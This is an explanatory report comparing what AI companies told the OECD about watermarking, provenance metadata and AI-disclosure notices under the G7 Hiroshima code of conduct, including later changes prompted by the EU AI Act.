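# What companies reported about marking AI-generated content under the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

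## What the code asks and how companies report on it

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is a Group of Seven (G7) initiative on governing advanced AI. Leaders of the G7, a forum of large industrial democracies, began it at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, and in October 2023 it led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. One of the code's 11 actions is meant to help people recognise when an image, a recording or a text came from an AI system. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a public questionnaire on the code. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had answered it.

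The answers on content marking differ mostly according to what each organisation makes. The large makers of image, audio and video generators described marking systems already used in their products. Most of the others described notices that tell users they are dealing with AI. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, likewise found widespread disclosure but limited use of technical marks. Nobody verified the answers before they were published online.

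### The five elements of Action 7

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, Action 7 consists of a headline and two short paragraphs. Under the headline, organisations are to "develop and deploy reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms, where technically feasible". Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how someone made or changed it. Authentication means confirming that such information is genuine. The two paragraphs contain five separate requests:

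1. Organisations should have authentication and provenance mechanisms for content that their advanced AI systems create, where this is appropriate and technically feasible. The one technique that the G7 names is watermarking, which means placing a signal in the content itself.
2. The provenance data should identify which service or model made the item. It need not include information about the user.
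3. Organisations should "endeavor to develop tools or APIs" (an API is an interface for other software) with which users can find out whether a particular item came from that organisation's system.
4. Organisations should collaborate and invest in research, as appropriate, to advance the field.
5. The G7 "further" encourages labels or disclaimers that let users know, where possible and appropriate, when they are interacting with an AI system.

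The fifth request, interaction disclosure, is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, not to mark the content it produces. A chatbot can identify itself on every screen while an essay copied from it carries no sign of its origin. An organisation can therefore fully meet element 5 without doing anything under element 1. Because both elements fall under Action 7, a report can appear to address that action without covering content marking.

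Action 7 does not define "reliable", set separate rules for text, images, audio and video, set a minimum rate at which a detector must find a mark, or require that a mark survive editing. The words "where technically feasible" probably matter most for text, because copying and pasting leaves a document's metadata behind and a hidden watermark has to sit in the choice of words. In Action 10, on technical standards, the G7 also encourages organisations to work on shared standards for watermarking and on ways to help users tell AI-generated content from other content.

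### How the marks differ

A company can mark one image in several ways at once, and the marks fail in different ways.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and records that follow it are publicly known as Content Credentials. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, compares them to a "nutrition label" because they can list who produced the content, when, with which tools, and what edits were made. A cryptographic signature lets software confirm who issued the record and detect later tampering.

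A hidden watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that is too faint for people to notice but that a matching detector can pick up. SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. A watermark usually holds much less information than metadata, perhaps only that a certain company's generator made the item.

Visible labels, such as a logo in the corner or a caption, need no software to read. Anyone can also crop them out.

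The first two methods need detection tools, since people cannot see signed metadata or a hidden watermark unaided. The Mozilla Foundation rated machine-readable marks only "fair" as a remedy for undisclosed AI content, partly because they depend on robust, unbiased detectors. Some detectors don't look for a mark and instead estimate from the content's appearance whether an AI made it, which is less certain evidence than a mark. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft paper (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), also evaluates fingerprinting, in which a company stores a compact signature of a piece of content and later compares other files against it.

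Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded street, and the file comes with Content Credentials, a hidden watermark and a small visible logo. A friend takes a screenshot on a phone and posts that instead of the original. The screenshot is a new file, so the credentials are gone, along with the date and editing history. The logo remains unless the friend cropped it, and the hidden watermark probably remains too, because it is part of the picture itself. The generator company's detection tool could have read both the credentials and the watermark in the original. In the screenshot it finds only the watermark, so it can identify the source but not recover the history.

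If the tool finds nothing, the picture may be a photograph, the work of another company's generator, or an image from the same generator that has lost its marks. OpenAI explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that its own checking tool gives no firm conclusion in this case. The company says it combines metadata with watermarks because metadata gives more context, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. A report that mentions only one of the two methods therefore describes a system with a known gap.

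### From the code to a questionnaire

The code included no way of finding out who followed it. The G7 promised in its text to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and others, and G7 ministers took this up in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a Brookings Institution review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 19 July and 6 September 2024, keeping their answers confidential.

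The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) lists the changes the participants wanted. Fourteen asked the OECD to merge repetitive questions. Twelve wanted clearer instructions, and nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms such as "advanced AI systems". Four were concerned about publicly disclosing confidential or commercially sensitive information.

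The working version of the reporting framework opened in February 2025. At the launch, the OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had pledged to report and invited first reports by 15 April. All 13 reported, though not all on time. Twelve reports were online by 23 April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

The framework has 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD estimates that an organisation needs three to four hours to answer them. Three of the questions are about content marking. They are worded the same way in an example report that the OECD (2025) filled with dummy text and in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), where they appear above the company's answers.

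| Question | What the OECD asks | Part of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 5a | What mechanisms, if any, let users know when they are interacting with the organisation's advanced AI systems | Element 5 |
| 5b | Whether the organisation uses provenance detection, labelling or watermarking that enables users to identify AI-generated content; if yes, how; and whether it uses international standards or best practices for this | Element 1, partly element 3, and Action 10 |
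| 6b | How the organisation collaborates on and invests in research on content authentication and provenance | Element 4 |

Question 5b combines several questions. Because it joins them with "or", an organisation can truthfully answer yes if it has any one of a watermark, a label or a detector, and the OECD does not ask it to address each separately. It also does not ask which products and media the marks cover, or how well the marks last. This may be partly because pilot participants wanted fewer and shorter questions.

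No question covers element 2, the identifier of the service or model. If a report doesn't mention it, a reader cannot tell whether the company leaves the identifier out or includes it and had no reason to say so. Element 3 is covered only slightly better, because "detection" in 5b could mean a public tool that anyone can use to check an image, as the G7 intended, or a system that only the company's own staff use.

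### The rules, and the word "signatory"

Reporting is voluntary and open to organisations in countries that are members of the OECD, belong to the Global Partnership on AI or adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Each organisation reports at least once a year, answers every question and attests that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. "Not applicable" counts as an answer, and Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations used it for multiple questions.

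Under the OECD's rules, its staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that no question is left blank, and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the report. The OECD then publishes the whole report under the organisation's name. It can remove an organisation from its list for acting inconsistently with its report or for giving inaccurate information, but someone outside the OECD would presumably have to notice the problem first. The OECD also states that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

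"Reporting organisation" is a more accurate term than "signatory" for the companies involved. The G7 wrote of organisations that "may endorse" the code, and the OECD writes of organisations that "commit to" it and complete the questionnaire. The public can inspect a set of reports but no separate list of signatures.

### Who reported

Bogen and colleagues counted nine reporting organisations from Japan, seven from the United States and eight from six other countries. Eighteen were large, meaning 250 employees or more. The annex to their review gives the full list.

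| Country | Large | Medium (50 to 249 employees) | Micro (under 10 employees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank | ABEJA | |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce | | West Lake Research & Education Service |
| Canada | TELUS, TELUS Digital | | |
| Germany | | KYP.ai | Data Privacy and AI |
| Denmark | Milestone | | |
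| Israel | AI21 | | |
| South Korea | | Fayston Preparatory School | |
| Romania | | | MGOIT |

The 24 organizations include a secondary school and a micro-sized consultancy, which answered the same questions about watermarking as Google did. Many of the 24 have no image or video generator whose output they could mark, so a count of how many mark their content would mean little.

Other sources give totals of 19, 20 or 25, mainly because reports kept arriving. According to the publication dates in the OECD's list, 19 were online by 23 April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* also gives 19, although its table of names has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice. TELUS Digital became the twentieth on 28 May. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) therefore gives both numbers, and the OECD's study of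 September 2025 covers the 20. The 2024 pilot also had 20 participants, but they were a different group, with members from Spain, Switzerland and other countries that are absent here. Reports from Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA followed between 15 October and 18 November, bringing the total to the 24 "2025 reports".

The Indian company Infosys then published a report on 29 December. This is why *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 25 organisations as of 1 May 2026. Later in May, the OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire, HAIP 2.0. The introduction to the new version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, describes the 2025 study as an analysis of 25 reports. This must be an error, because five of those reports did not yet exist when the study came out.

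Several important makers of generative tools are missing from the 24: Meta, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok), the image-generator company Midjourney and the French developer Mistral AI. None of them had joined the OECD's list by late November 2026 either. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the absence of Meta and Mistral AI, which both sat on the task force that informed the framework's design, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. A company that did not report may still mark its content, and some of these companies publish material on the subject elsewhere. But without Midjourney, the 2025 reports include no company whose main business is generating images, so their coverage of visual media mostly reflects the practices of a few very large firms.

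## OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon: makers of image, audio and video tools

All four companies reported marking AI-generated images. OpenAI used signed metadata, Google used a hidden watermark, and Microsoft and Amazon used both in some of their products. Only Google reported marking text. OpenAI has since added a hidden watermark to its images, and in October 2026 it announced a text watermark in response to a European law.

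### OpenAI

Question 5a is about telling people when they are interacting with AI. OpenAI mostly answered it by pointing to its answer on content marking, but added that developers who build on its platform must make sure that chatbots and other automated systems tell people they are AI, unless the context makes this obvious. OpenAI did not describe any notice in ChatGPT itself, perhaps because it thinks nobody could mistake ChatGPT for a person.

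OpenAI's main measure in its answer to 5b is Content Credentials, metadata that records how and when its platform created or changed an item. OpenAI attaches them to images from DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o and to videos from Sora. The metadata comes close to the identifier of the service or model requested in element 2 of Action 7. Sora videos also carry a visible watermark. For Voice Engine, a tool for producing custom synthetic voices, OpenAI uses a hidden audio watermark that it describes as hard to remove.

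Sora videos had two kinds of mark, while images had only metadata, which a screenshot removes. OpenAI's 2025 answer also doesn't mention text, which is most of what ChatGPT produces, or any tool the public could use to check whether content is AI-generated.

On research, OpenAI answers 6b only by referring to its answer to 5b. The relevant items there are its seat on C2PA's steering committee and its membership of a task force on synthetic content at NIST, the US standards agency. OpenAI also lists a $2 million fund it set up with Microsoft, but the fund supports education about AI, not research on marking.

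OpenAI filled several of these gaps in 2026. On 19 May it began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its API. It also gained "conforming" product status under C2PA, which gives other platforms a trusted way to read its credentials and pass them on. The same day it opened a preview of a public tool that checks uploaded images for both Content Credentials and an OpenAI SynthID mark. On 31 July OpenAI extended the watermark and the tool to some audio, and let developers build the same checks into their own software.

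The tool recognised only OpenAI's content at launch, so someone checking a picture of unknown origin may have to try several companies' tools. OpenAI said it wanted to support checks across platforms. Its announcement contains no detection rates for images or audio.

### Google

In answer to question 5a, Google cited introductory screens and FAQ pages, such as the Gemini apps FAQ, that tell people they are using an AI system. It also mentioned disclaimers that outputs may be inaccurate. These help users judge an answer, but they are not quite the same as telling users a machine wrote it.

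Google's answer to question 5b is mainly about SynthID. The watermark already covered images and audio, and by April 2025 Google had extended it to text and video from the Gemini app and website. Google described these methods as "still nascent and case-specific" but did not say in which cases they work or fail, which is what someone relying on a SynthID result would most need to know.

Google also reported a feature for checking images, "About this image", which shows how other websites use and describe a picture, along with its metadata and any SynthID watermark. The feature partly meets element 3, the request for tools that users can apply themselves, and predates OpenAI's public tool by more than a year. Google described no equivalent for audio, video or text.

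Google released the text version of SynthID as open-source software, which developers can use to watermark text from their own language models and detect it later. The release does not help a teacher who wants to know whether Gemini wrote an essay.

Google sits on the C2PA steering committee, and in April 2025 it was building the standard into Search, Ads and YouTube, with more services to follow. These services mostly display material that other people made, so this work is separate from marking Google's own output. Google did not report that Gemini attached Content Credentials to the images it generated. OpenAI's answer was nearly the opposite, with credentials on images but no hidden watermark. In answer to 6b, Google again mentioned its C2PA membership and the release of the text watermark.

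The largest later change is the spread of SynthID beyond Google. OpenAI uses it for images and audio. Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, reports that Anthropic chose a version of it for text from its Claude models. The magazine also reports that Google marks "most" of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video. That is vague, but Google's own 2025 answer contains no estimate.

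OpenAI and Google both use SynthID, but they do not yet share a detector. OpenAI's tool looks only for SynthID marks from OpenAI, so an image could still be from Gemini if the tool finds no mark. Signed metadata is further along, because software from different companies can read the same kind of record. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, found that large providers had converged on the C2PA standard for images, audio and video.

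### Microsoft

Microsoft gave the most concrete answer of the four to question 5a. Its internal rules require products to disclose that people are interacting with AI. Copilot in Bing displays a notice saying so and cites sources so users can check its claims.

Microsoft's answer to 5b is mostly about elections. It opens with the number of people who voted in 2024 and the Tech Accord, an agreement among 27 technology companies to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It then lists several measures unrelated to marking content, such as a website where candidates could report deepfakes and instructions that kept Microsoft's chatbots from guessing at voting dates. Microsoft says generative AI did not play a central role in undermining the elections, partly because of precautions by governments, nonprofits and companies, but it offers no evidence that content marking contributed.

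The answer does contain three marking measures:

- **Content Credentials.** By 2023 Microsoft was automatically attaching them to everything that DALL·E models generated in Azure OpenAI Service (its cloud service for developers), Bing Image Creator, Copilot, Designer and Paint.
- **A hidden watermark.** In September 2024 Microsoft added one to all DALL·E images from Azure OpenAI Service. It reported that the mark withstands common changes such as resizing and cropping.
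- **The Content Integrity pilot.** From March 2024, political campaigns in the EU and the United States, election authorities and selected news organisations could add credentials to their own genuine material. A phone app from Microsoft's partner Truepic could sign photos, video and audio as the user recorded them.

In the pilot, campaigns sign their real videos, whereas watermarking marks AI output. Voters can use the signatures to confirm those videos, even if a forger uses a generator that leaves no marks. The method depends on people checking, and an unsigned video may still be real.

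Microsoft also reported that its watermark can help recover the information in Content Credentials after someone has removed them. Presumably software uses the watermark to look up a stored copy of the record. Someone could then trace a screenshot to the image's editing history as well as to the company, which a simple watermark does not allow. Microsoft did not explain who can do this lookup, only that "specialized tools" can identify the watermark.

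Microsoft and OpenAI both offer OpenAI's DALL·E, and their reports show that marks can differ between services that run the same model. In April 2025, DALL·E images from Microsoft's Azure, a cloud service for developers, had credentials and a hidden watermark. OpenAI reported only credentials for DALL·E 3 images from its own service. Microsoft did not report the hidden watermark for Bing Image Creator, Designer or Paint either, though consumers are more likely to use these than Azure.

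LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, automatically labels posts whose files carry C2PA data. Microsoft mentioned this elsewhere in its report, under technical standards for risk assessment. The labels matter because credentials are of little use to most viewers if no platform displays them. Microsoft did not mention marks on text, or on audio and video from its own generators.

Microsoft reported more research than the other three. It helped found C2PA and has co-chaired it since the start. Its Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on responsible AI, was leading a study of how well methods for marking images, video and audio work, alone and in combination, and how vulnerable they are to attack. Microsoft's 2026 paper by Young and colleagues covers the same subject. Another Microsoft team was studying detection tools and the public's ability to recognise AI-generated content.

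### Amazon

Amazon reported on 31 October 2025, six months after the others, and focused on its Nova family of models. These include Canvas for images, Reel for video, Sonic for speech, and models that write text. The report contains little about the many other businesses in which Amazon uses AI.

Within that narrow scope, Amazon's marking is the most consistent of the four companies'. Amazon puts a hidden watermark in all images from Canvas, all videos from Reel and all speech from Sonic. It also attaches Content Credentials to images from Canvas and the older Titan Image Generator. Amazon says the Sonic watermark allows "reliable attribution" of a recording to that particular model, which element 2 calls for, but it gave no figure to support the claim of reliability.

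Amazon was still working to add Content Credentials to AWS Elemental MediaConvert, a service that converts video for broadcasters. News organisations and sports channels could then sign their footage, and distributors could confirm where it came from. Like Microsoft's pilot, this would mostly authenticate genuine material.

Asked in 5a about interaction disclosure, Amazon replied that Nova models include "content provenance, watermarking, and detection mechanisms". This answer is incomplete, because a caller talking to a voice assistant built on Sonic cannot hear a watermark. Amazon may well require its customers to disclose the use of AI, but it did not mention this in its answer.

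Amazon described its detection tools in more detail under general transparency than in the section on content marking. It wrote that "detection solutions" let users verify whether content came from Nova models, but did not explain where to find them, who may use them or which media they accept. In its answer on research, Amazon named only its work with C2PA, whose steering committee it joined in September 2024.

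### The EU code and the return to text

Since the four companies reported, the European Union has made a similar request legally binding. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. In June 2026 the European Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which sets out how companies can comply. Information Age reports that the rules took effect on 2 August and cover text unless it is very short.

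The first draft of the code had two parts, according to a summary by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026). One covered marking and detection by providers of AI systems. The other covered how organisations that use such systems label deepfakes and AI-generated text about matters of public interest. Providers would commit to several layers of marking, so metadata alone, which is all OpenAI reported for its images in April 2025, would probably not have met that draft.

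Information Age lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the code, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg puts the total at roughly 190. Meta is on the list although it never submitted a HAIP report. Amazon is not among the five, but they are only examples from a much longer list. OpenAI's position became firmer over time. On 11 June, it announced its "support" for the code in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), and in a later statement it wrote of "our commitments under the Code".

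Text was the hardest part of those commitments. In 2023 OpenAI released a tool for recognising AI-written text without a watermark, but withdrew it the same year because it was not accurate enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, slightly alters the model's choice of words in a statistical pattern that a detector can find.

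Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU within weeks. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use the detector, which does not reveal the user or the prompt. OpenAI said it was keeping the detector from the public because it could miss watermarks or raise false alarms.

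OpenAI's test results make that caution understandable. OpenAI set the detector to falsely flag about 1% of unmarked passages. At that setting, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where writers have less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

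Suppose a university checks 1,000 short texts, 50 of which came from a watermarked model. At the 80% rate, the detector flags 40 of the 50, but it also flags nine or ten of the other 950, so about one in five flagged texts is not watermarked. If students had changed a quarter of the words in each of those 50, the detector would catch eight or nine of them and still flag nine or ten of the others, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

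The law has therefore led companies to mark text before most people have a way to detect the marks. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, who was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

### The four answers compared

The table covers the answers to questions 5a, 5b and 6b in the 2025 reports, plus Amazon's remark under general transparency about detection. It leaves out everything the companies did later.

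| Element of Action 7 | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marks on images | Reported: Content Credentials | Reported: SynthID | Reported: Content Credentials; hidden watermark in Azure OpenAI Service | Reported: Content Credentials and hidden watermark |
| 1. Marks on video | Reported: Content Credentials and visible watermark | Reported: SynthID | Not mentioned | Reported: hidden watermark |
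| 1. Marks on audio | Reported: hidden watermark in Voice Engine | Reported: SynthID | Not mentioned | Reported: hidden watermark |
| 1. Marks on text | Not mentioned | Reported: SynthID in Gemini | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2. Identifier of service or model | Reported in part: credentials refer to OpenAI's platform | Not mentioned | Reported in part: credentials give source and history | Reported for speech |
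| 3. Tools for users to check content | Not mentioned | Reported for images | Not mentioned | Reported without details |
| 4. Collaboration and research | Reported: C2PA, NIST task force | Reported: C2PA, open-source text watermark | Reported: C2PA, Aether study | Reported: C2PA |
| 5. Interaction disclosure | Reported as a rule for outside developers | Reported: introductory screens, FAQs | Reported: notice in Copilot in Bing | Not mentioned |
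| Planned or unfinished | None mentioned | C2PA in Search, Ads, YouTube and further services | Results of the Aether study | Content Credentials in MediaConvert |

A company may have had a measure that is marked "not mentioned." For example, OpenAI gave researchers a preview of an image detector in 2024 and wrote about it in its May 2026 announcement, but left it out of its 2025 answer on content marking.

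Amazon and Microsoft reported marking all output from certain generators, but none of the four companies estimated the share of its total AI-generated output that carries a mark. Reporting a mark does not show how well it works, and none of the companies gave a detection rate or a false alarm rate. On whether marks survive editing, Microsoft mentioned resizing and cropping, Amazon called its speech watermark "robust", and OpenAI called its audio watermark hard to remove. No company listed the edits that destroy its marks.

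The OECD did not ask for any of this, but large companies that run these systems have probably done such tests already. A study for the European Commission (2026) on marking AI-generated text uses five criteria that would also suit other media: (1) how well a method distinguishes AI content from human content, (2) how well the mark survives editing, (3) how consistently it works and how hard it is to forge, (4) how easily people can check it, and (5) whether one detector could work across providers. The four reports contain some information on the last two criteria, but they describe the first three only in general terms, without measurements.

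## Anthropic and the other reporting organisations

Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI and Google, but its 2025 report does not describe any marking of Claude's output. The company had no image generator at the time. Many of the other reporting organisations also work mainly with text or sell to businesses, so it is less obvious how much they should do under Action 7.

### Anthropic

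Anthropic (2025) submitted one of the shortest reports. Bogen and colleagues counted 10 pages, compared with 60 in Microsoft's. Most of Anthropic's answers only name a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on how the company meets its voluntary commitments.

Anthropic answered question 5a, on interaction disclosure, in the report itself. People who sign up for Claude.ai see a reminder that they will be dealing with an AI assistant. The consumer terms contain disclaimers, and users see reminders during conversations that Claude can make mistakes. Developers who build on Claude get documentation about the nature of the AI and how best to use it.

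Most of these measures cover only people who use Claude through Anthropic's own products. Someone using a bank's help chat built on Claude, for example, depends on the bank to tell them that it uses AI. OpenAI reported a rule that developers must disclose the use of AI unless it is obvious, while Anthropic reported guidance but no such rule.

Anthropic answered the question on content marking (5b) with one sentence directing readers to the "Transparency of AI Generation" section of the Hub. It gave the same direction for 6b, on research. That section is about 50 words long in the 28 August 2025 version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2025). It lists Claude's outputs as text, "text-based artifacts" (documents, code and similar files) and text read aloud by the software. It says that watermarking "is most commonly applied to image outputs, which we do not currently provide", and that Anthropic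 continues to work with industry and academia to keep up with developments.

Anthropic's answer suggests that it marked nothing but doesn't say so explicitly, and the reason it gives applies only to images. Google had already reported a watermark for text from Gemini, and OpenAI had reported one for synthetic speech, as Amazon did later that year. Anthropic may have thought that a voice reading out a chatbot's replies was unlikely to deceive anyone, but it didn't make that argument. The answer also gives little detail about research, with no project or partner named.

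Anthropic has since changed its position on marking text. Information Age reported that it chose a version of SynthID for Claude and agreed to the EU code. Claude produced text all along, so the new legal duty probably explains the change better than anything about the product.

### What a link leaves out

The OECD dates Anthropic's report to 15 April 2025, four and a half months before the August version of the Hub. The passage on watermarking may have changed between those dates.

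Anthropic certainly edited other parts of the Hub in between. The August version mentions the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that the US government adopted only in June 2025. The report also directs readers to a section called "Security During External Testing", which in August was titled "Cybersecurity During External Testing". These edits are small, but they show that the text that the answers rely on was changing. A PDF copy of the report preserves the link but not the linked text. The link also leads to the Hub's general page on voluntary commitments, where the reader has to find the right section by its title.

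If Anthropic started watermarking Claude's text and updated the Hub the same day, anyone who then followed the link in the April 2025 report would read about a watermark that did not exist when Anthropic submitted the report. They could easily conclude that Anthropic was marking text in early 2025.

The link also weakens the organisation's attestation that its information is accurate. The organisation can rewrite the linked page, so it is hard to establish which words it attested to.

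A reasonable argument for the Hub is that one page is easier to keep correct than several. Several of Anthropic's voluntary commitments overlap, and the Hub's section on AI generation serves both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul AI Business Pledge. But Anthropic could have pasted 50 words into the form, with a date, and linked to the Hub for later changes.

### Seven other answers

This comparison covers seven of the 19 remaining organisations: Salesforce, AI21, NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI and SoftBank. It leaves out the other 12, including Rakuten, Preferred Networks and TELUS, so the pattern may not hold for the whole group.

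None of the seven reported a watermark or signed metadata in answer to question 5b. Salesforce came closest, reporting disclaimers and an internal log. AI21, Fujitsu, KDDI and SoftBank described work still in development. NEC wrote only about informing its customers, and NTT gave reasons why marking did not suit its services. None reported relying on a supplier's marks.

| Organisation | 5b: marks on content | 5a: interaction disclosure | 6b: research on marking |
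|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Link to the Hub | Sign-up notices, terms, reminders | Same link |
| Salesforce | Disclaimers; log for administrators | Notices; customers must disclose AI | Studies of what customers expect |
| AI21 | In development, no details | Terms for customers; models directed not to pose as human | No project named |
| NTT | None: text only, notices left to service agreements | Guidelines and explanatory sessions | No project named |
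| NEC | None described | Licence agreement | Detection of AI output |
| Fujitsu | Not in use | Explanation during contract process | Detection of disinformation |
| KDDI | Not yet deployed | Principle of disclosing AI use | Image watermarks; detection of machine translation |
| SoftBank | Under research | Principle in internal guidelines | Joint studies with companies and universities |

Salesforce (2025), which sells software for managing customers, reported that it requires a disclaimer or notice on all its AI features. Its Audit Trail, a log of what the AI did, lets an administrator at a client company find out which content the AI generated. The log is a provenance record, but someone who receives an AI-written email can't see it. Salesforce also suggested that such an email "might" carry a disclaimer saying that software wrote it. Unlike the log, this disclaimer would travel with the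 text, but Salesforce did not report that its products add one.

In the information security section of its report, Salesforce lists watermarking as one of its defences against theft of intellectual property and as a way to detect content for monitoring. It left this out of its answer to 5b, presumably because the mark is for its own use. SoftBank (2025), a Japanese telecoms company, similarly reported research on "fingerprinting technology to claim the ownership of our models". Neither company reported giving the public a way to recognise AI content with these techniques.

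### Work in development

KDDI (2025), another Japanese telecoms company, gave the clearest of the research answers. It wrote that it had not yet put any marking into operation, but named two lines of research at its subsidiary KDDI Research. One is watermarks that identify the source of an image. The other is a method for detecting machine-translated text, which the subsidiary's researchers published in 2021. The method uses software to translate a passage into another language and back, then measures how similar the result is to the original. It needs no watermark, but it was built to recognise translations, not text that a chatbot writes from scratch.

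SoftBank's answer is easier to misread as a yes. It wrote in 5b that it researches detection, labelling and watermarking with reference to international standards, but it did not say until 6b that this work was still at the research and development stage.

Fujitsu (2025), a Japanese IT company, said it was not using any of these mechanisms. It described a Japanese government project, with partners from industry and universities, to build a platform against disinformation. Fujitsu argues that separate detectors for fake text, images, audio and video are only partial solutions, and that software should also collect and compare surrounding evidence. This is a sensible argument about judging suspicious material from unknown sources, but it is less relevant to Action 7's main request, because Fujitsu knows which content its own systems generate and could mark it without having to detect it.

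AI21 (2025), an Israeli developer of language models, gave the shortest account. It said it was developing technology in this area, but that "disclosure of the details can degrade it's efficacy". Someone who knows exactly how a watermark works may find it easier to remove or forge, but that doesn't explain why AI21 didn't say which products the technology would cover or whether users could check for a mark. By contrast, Google has released its text watermark as open-source software, and OpenAI later published detection rates while restricting access to its detector.

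AI21 releases some models as open source. People who run these models on their own computers can usually leave out a watermarking step that takes place while the model generates text, which is a further difficulty that AI21 did not mention.

According to the OECD's list, neither AI21 nor SoftBank had published a second report by 19 November 2026, although the framework calls for one every year. Their reports therefore don't show whether the research led to a product. Anthropic and the other five have newer reports, so their answers above describe 2025 and may not match what they do now.

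### Telling the customer, or the customer's customer

Several of these companies sell mainly to other businesses, and their answers about telling users they are interacting with AI describe only what they tell the buyer. During the contract process, Fujitsu explains its use of AI. NEC (2025), another Japanese IT company, said in answer to question 5a that it prepares a licence agreement for each AI model and system.

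This works when the buyer's own staff use the system, but less well when the buyer offers it to the public. For example, if an insurer buys a chatbot, its purchasing department will have read the licence, but the policyholders who use the chatbot will not have.

Salesforce and AI21 address disclosure through their terms for customers. Salesforce's policy requires customers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI feature and forbids them from passing off AI-generated content as human work. AI21 bars customers from misleading users about interactions with its models. Neither company described how it enforces these terms. AI21 also directs its models not to present themselves as human "on many dimensions", which could still work if a customer forgets to add a notice.

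KDDI and SoftBank described principles more than mechanisms. KDDI cited "accountability", which it said includes disclosing the use of AI. SoftBank cited an internal guideline that services should tell users that AI is in use. Neither gave an example of a product that does this.

### When Action 7 applies

NTT, Japan's largest telecoms group, made the most explicit case for not marking content. It wrote that its services based on language models produce only text (NTT, 2025). It said that messages identifying text as AI-generated may affect the user experience, so it handles them through service agreements. NTT plans to consider the available technical tools if it adds image generation.

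NTT in effect answered "not applicable", though not in those words, and gave its reasons. It said what its services produce, who decides whether a notice appears, and what would make it reconsider. Readers can later check whether NTT has launched an image service.

Still, only part of the reasoning is about whether Action 7 applies. The G7 makes no exception for text and asks for marks where they are appropriate and technically feasible. Google's practice suggests that at least some developers could mark text by April 2025. NTT's concern about user experience is a reason not to show a label, but it doesn't rule out a hidden watermark, which adds no message to the screen. NTT might have objected, though, that a watermark would slightly alter the wording.

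The case for leaving text unmarked is stronger for some uses than others, and the explanation "We only produce text" does not distinguish between them. NTT's report is largely about systems that answer questions from a client's own documents. An employee who asks such a system about travel expenses already knows that it is AI, so the answer doesn't need a watermark, and a statistical watermark would be hard to detect in perhaps two sentences. If the same employee has the system draft a 600-word public statement, readers outside the company don't know that AI wrote it, and the text is long enough for a watermark to have a reasonable chance of working.

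All seven organisations wrote something under 5b, but NEC didn't say whether it marks AI-generated content. It wrote that it sells mainly to businesses and assumes that customers receive an explanation of the generated content in advance. On standards, it repeated a sentence from its answer to an earlier question about risk management, which cites OWASP, a group that works on software security. Elsewhere NEC mentioned updating its policies on image generation services because of copyright risks, so it had reason to consider images, whether it sells such services or only uses them.

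The word "provenance" also caused some confusion. NTT began its answer to 5b with its contracts with data providers, and Salesforce began its answer to 5a with data provenance and consent to use training data. Both passages are about where a model's training material came from, which neither question covers.

A company that does not build models has a better claim to exemption, at least going by the wording. The G7 addressed its code to organisations that develop advanced AI, and question 5a covers only systems "developed by your organization". None of the seven made this argument, and at least four of them (Salesforce, AI21, NEC and SoftBank) develop their own models.

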